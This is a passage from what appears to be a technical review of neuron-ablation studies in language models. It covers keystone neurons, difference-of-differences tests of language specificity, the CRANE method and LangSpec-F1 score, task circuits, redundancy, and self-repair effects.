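Some neurons have no special role in any one language or task, yet zeroing them always does more damage than zeroing random ones. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* calls them keystone neurons. It finds them by running a model on four prompts: a general knowledge question, a math problem, a programming task and a school math problem in Chinese. It keeps the neurons that are among the most active on all four, then zeroes more and more of them, starting with the most active, until the model collapses. Since the zeroing continues until the model collapses, the surprising result is how few neurons it takes.

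In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it takes 90 neurons, or 0.0072 percent of about 1.25 million. The study counts every row or column of the attention and feed-forward matrices as a neuron. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MGSM, a set of multilingual math problems, along with perplexity on web text.

| Intervention | MMLU | MGSM | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
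| None | 71.3 | 79.2 | 11.8 |
| 90 keystone neurons zeroed | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| 90 random neurons zeroed | 70.6 | 77.0 | 11.8 |
| 90 neurons with large weight norms zeroed | 67.6 | 64.5 | 13.6 |
| 1,408 random neurons zeroed | 70.5 | 80.2 | 12.0 |
| 14,272 random neurons zeroed | 49.7 | 39.8 | 19.0 |
| 43,136 random neurons zeroed | 21.4 | 1.2 | 142 |
| 144,064 random neurons zeroed | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |
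| Keystone neurons replaced by others from the same layer and type of matrix | 0 | 0 | 3,647 |

Zeroing random neurons brought every score to zero only when 1,600 times as many were zeroed. Drawing the 90 random neurons from a single type of matrix made little difference, with MGSM scores between 76.4 and 79.6. Weight norm explains more in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zeroing as many high-norm neurons as there are keystone neurons lowered its MGSM score from 87.0 to 32.4 percent, which is still far from zero.

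The replacement experiment tests whether the model collapses only under zero ablation. It replaces each keystone neuron with an ordinary neuron from the same place in the model, so nothing is set to zero, and the model still collapses. The model also collapses when the keystone neurons are fixed at a constant value, such as their average activation. None of the controls matches the keystone neurons' unusually high activity, so that activity could still be why removing them does so much harm.

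Zeroing these neurons produced a gap over random of 77 points on MGSM, but it also reduced scores on programming and English math problems to zero. The MGSM gap alone therefore doesn't show that these neurons specifically handle multilingual reasoning.

In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 keystone neurons reduced all four benchmark scores to zero. As on MMLU-ProX, these scores are below the guessing rate, so they probably don't measure lost knowledge. Perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with a rise to 17.2 when random neurons were zeroed. A model that still predicts text this well probably hasn't lost every ability, contrary to the paper's claim. It may instead have stopped finishing its answers in the required form.

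*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from zeroing individual parameters. Removing the most important 1 percent of parameters in a core shared by several languages raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, while removing language-specific parameters left the model mostly working.

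### The difference of differences

The remedy is to measure the gap over random in a comparison language too, and subtract it. With J for Japanese and E for English, and the same S_R and S_T as before, this gives

$$D = (S_R^{J} - S_T^{J}) - (S_R^{E} - S_T^{E})$$

Here is an example with invented token F1 scores:

| | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Random neurons zeroed | 0.42 | 0.58 |
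| Chosen neurons zeroed | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Gap over random | 0.12 | 0.06 |

D is 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06, so half of the Japanese gap also appears in English. Unlike D, Zhao and colleagues' difference score doesn't subtract a random baseline.

D needs its own significance test. In the example, zeroing the chosen neurons lowers the score by 0.15 in Japanese and 0.08 in English, so D is 0.07. The researcher can calculate D for every random set and count how many reach 0.07. Huang's five attention heads easily passed the ordinary comparison with random heads but failed the test on D in the larger run.

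D can also mislead when the languages or tasks start from different scores. Zeroing the 90 keystone neurons reduced the scores on both MGSM and MMLU to zero. The gap is 77.0 points on MGSM and 70.6 on MMLU, so D is 6.4 points, but only because the score with random neurons zeroed was higher on MGSM. Dividing each gap by that score gives 100 percent for both tests, so D is not evidence here of a special role in multilingual math. In the invented example, the same calculation gives 29 percent for Japanese and 10 percent for English, so the conclusion holds on either scale. It is hard to claim specificity when the two scales disagree.

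### CRANE

Le and Li argue that a neuron can respond to a language without being necessary for it, so they define language specificity by the effect of zeroing the neuron. To find candidates, CRANE divides the model's output score among the units that produced it, layer by layer, keeping the total the same at each layer. A neuron's share is its relevance for the input text.

The next step is to calculate the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance R over many texts in one language, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation:

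$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis is high when a few texts have values far from the average. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 on one text in 100 and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is about 98. If it has a relevance of 1 on half the texts, its kurtosis is 1. CRANE selects neurons whose kurtosis is high in one language and low in the others.

Kurtosis seems an odd way to look for necessary neurons. A neuron that matters about equally for every Vietnamese text would have low kurtosis, and making all of a neuron's relevances a thousand times smaller wouldn't change its kurtosis. But Le and Li use kurtosis only to pick candidates, which they then test by zeroing.

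#### A score for language specificity

Their score, LangSpec-F1, combines two quantities. If Δ is the loss in the target language, Δ′ the largest loss in any other language and S the original score in the target language, then

$$P = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta'}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the Vietnamese set in Llama-2-7B, Δ is 14.9 points, Δ′ (in English) is 10.6 and S is 37.2, so P is 0.58, R is 0.40 and the score is 0.47. The English set scored 0.33 and the Chinese set 0.08. The LAPE sets scored 0.001 for English, 0.034 for Chinese and 0 for Vietnamese. The random sets all scored higher, at 0.13, 0.15 and 0.06 respectively.

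LangSpec-F1 has a serious flaw, because it rewards general collapse. A keystone-like set that reduced all three languages to zero would score between 0.60 and 0.71, higher than any CRANE set. The score also doesn't subtract the random baseline. The following table does, using the paper's accuracies to calculate each gap in percentage points:

| Neurons zeroed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
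|---|---|---|---|
| English set | 7.7 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Chinese set | 0.1 | −1.5 | 2.6 |
| Vietnamese set | 9.7 | 4.5 | 13.7 |

Only the Vietnamese set did the most damage in its own language. Its D is 4.0 points with English as the comparison and about 9 with Chinese. The English set harmed Vietnamese slightly more than English. Each language also had a different test, which could explain part of the differences between languages. Belebele, the Vietnamese test, exists in all three languages, so using it for all of them would have avoided this problem.

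The pattern changed when Le and Li had GPT-4o grade open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The Chinese set's gap over random was 0.69 in Chinese, 0.43 in Vietnamese and only 0.01 in English, so the set looks at least partly specific to Chinese. The Vietnamese set's gap was 0.14 in Vietnamese and 0.60 in English. The intact model averaged only 1.9 to 3.2, so its scores had little room to fall. Still, it seems that neurons can be specific to a language when the model writes an answer but not when it chooses one, or the reverse.

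### Selective on text but not on questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found much clearer separation between languages when they measured the loss on ordinary text. They studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four domains: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron, they calculated what share of its average activation, ignoring sign, came from each domain:

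$$\sigma_{d} = \frac{M_{d}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d'}}$$

Here M_d is the neuron's average activation on domain d. They first excluded the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest average activation overall, which should remove many keystone-like neurons. They then zeroed the 2 percent with the highest share for each domain and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing an equal number of random neurons.

In the three models, zeroing a domain's own neurons raised the loss on that domain's text by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats more than zeroing random neurons did. When the loss rises by 1 nat, the model typically gives the correct next token about 37 percent of its former probability. The average effect on the other domains was between −0.06 and 0.01 nats. These sets of neurons are therefore highly selective, as measured by the difference of differences.

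The neurons were much less selective on GSM8K, a set of school math problems in English. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons. Zeroing the English neurons had a clear effect only in Llama-3.2-3B, where it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points. Zeroing the Chinese neurons in the same model lowered accuracy on these English problems by 10.0 points. The test used only 150 questions and one set of random neurons, so the smaller effects are uncertain. But the code result appeared in all three models, and shows that neurons can look specific to one domain on text and still matter for questions in another.

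Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with four groups of school subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. No neuron had more than 60 percent of its activation in one group. They describe the damage as flat across subjects, with the loss on a neuron set's own subject at most 2.4 times the loss on the others. But they report average losses of 12 to 18 points on a set's own subject and 3 to 8 on the others, which imply a ratio of at least 3.9 in one model. The subject sets therefore seem somewhat selective, though less so than the language sets.

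### Necessary but not specific

The most systematic evidence that necessity and specificity do not always occur together comes from a study that was not multilingual. Li and Subramani tested five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each unit mattered to the answer and took the top 10 percent. The units that appeared in at least half of these lists formed the task's circuit. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

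They measure necessity as the gap over a matched random set, divided by the intact accuracy. To measure specificity, they compare the loss on one task from zeroing its own circuit with the average loss on that same task from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks. These losses all come from the same questions, so differences between tests can't distort the comparison, although differences in circuit size might.

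They did this with two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP, and at two levels of detail. The larger units are attention heads and whole feed-forward layers.

| Units | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole layers | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

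With EAP-IG, zeroing the larger circuits did far more damage than zeroing random sets, but zeroing another task's circuit was almost as harmful as zeroing the task's own. The circuits for different tasks shared many feed-forward layers. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, including under mean ablation, where the gaps were 36.1 and 30.7 points. This is encouraging for neuron-level studies of languages, though none of the six tasks was in a language other than English.

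The neurons that mattered varied a great deal from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4 percent of those that mattered for one example belonged to the task's shared circuit. In one task, the model had to work out which of two people named earlier in a sentence had received something. Zeroing that task's shared neurons didn't change accuracy at all.

A follow-up with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Zeroing the 256 features shared by most examples of this task left accuracy at 100 percent, but zeroing each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The shared features probably represent the sentence template, while others select the name. Similarly, a fixed list of neurons for Japanese could miss neurons the model depends on to answer individual Japanese questions.

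### Why a small loss can hide dependence

A small loss can also occur because other neurons do the same job. In a model with feed-forward units designed to perform logical operations, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating single units changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since training had spread each feature over many units. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain neuron groups on two-step questions and found that more than one group can suffice for the same answer.

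Redundant neurons do the same job even before an ablation, whereas self-repair appears only after one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, a later attention layer supported the original answer more strongly. Late feed-forward layers that had been suppressing that answer also suppressed it less. On average, the compensation was only partial.

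Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on general text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied widely between heads and between tokens, and sometimes the correct token's score rose after the head was removed.

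Possibly 30 percent of the repair came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream according to its length. Removing a head's output often makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Zeroing neurons could have the same effect.

#### Compensation that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later units already oppose an earlier neuron in the intact model, and that later units don't switch on in response to damage. The opposition is proportional to the strength of the earlier neuron's signal, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. They tested four models on true and false versions of the same statement. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict.

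They set these neurons to a series of values on a scale called λ. A λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value for the statement, −1 is its value for the opposite version, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later unit r was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A negative slope γ means that the unit opposes the earlier neuron's signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two other values fairly well. A unit that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

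This scale also shows how zero ablation can hide dependence. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true version of a statement and 1 on the false version. On the true version, setting the activation to zero corresponds to a λ of −1.67 and pushes the model towards "false" more strongly than setting it to 1 would. On the false version, zero ablation also pushes the model towards "false", which makes the correct answer more likely. A score averaged over both versions might therefore barely change, even though the model relies on the neuron.

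#### Ways to look again

Zeroing more neurons can expose redundancy, as it did with Liu and colleagues' relation questions. But it also does more general damage, as the keystone study's random sweep shows, so the random sets have to grow with the chosen set.

If backup neurons become active only when the original neurons fail, zeroing the backups alone has no effect, so they look irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the original set first, then measures how much more damage removing each remaining unit causes. In a multilingual experiment, a researcher could zero the Japanese set, look for neurons whose importance has grown, and then zero both groups together.

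Graded removal, which lowers activations in steps, can show whether the score falls steadily or only once activations drop below some level. It can also reveal effects in opposite directions that zeroing alone would miss. The replacement value matters too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that zeroing neurons and replacing their activations with those from another input gave completely opposite results for the same neurons.

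Another approach is to restore activations instead of removing them. A researcher could give the model a Japanese question with a different answer, then copy in the chosen neurons' activations from the original question. If the original answer returns, those activations carry enough information to change the answer when the rest of the model is working. But they may not be necessary, because other neurons might carry the same information. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues more generally that when a model has redundant parts, restoring one can succeed even though removing it does no harm.
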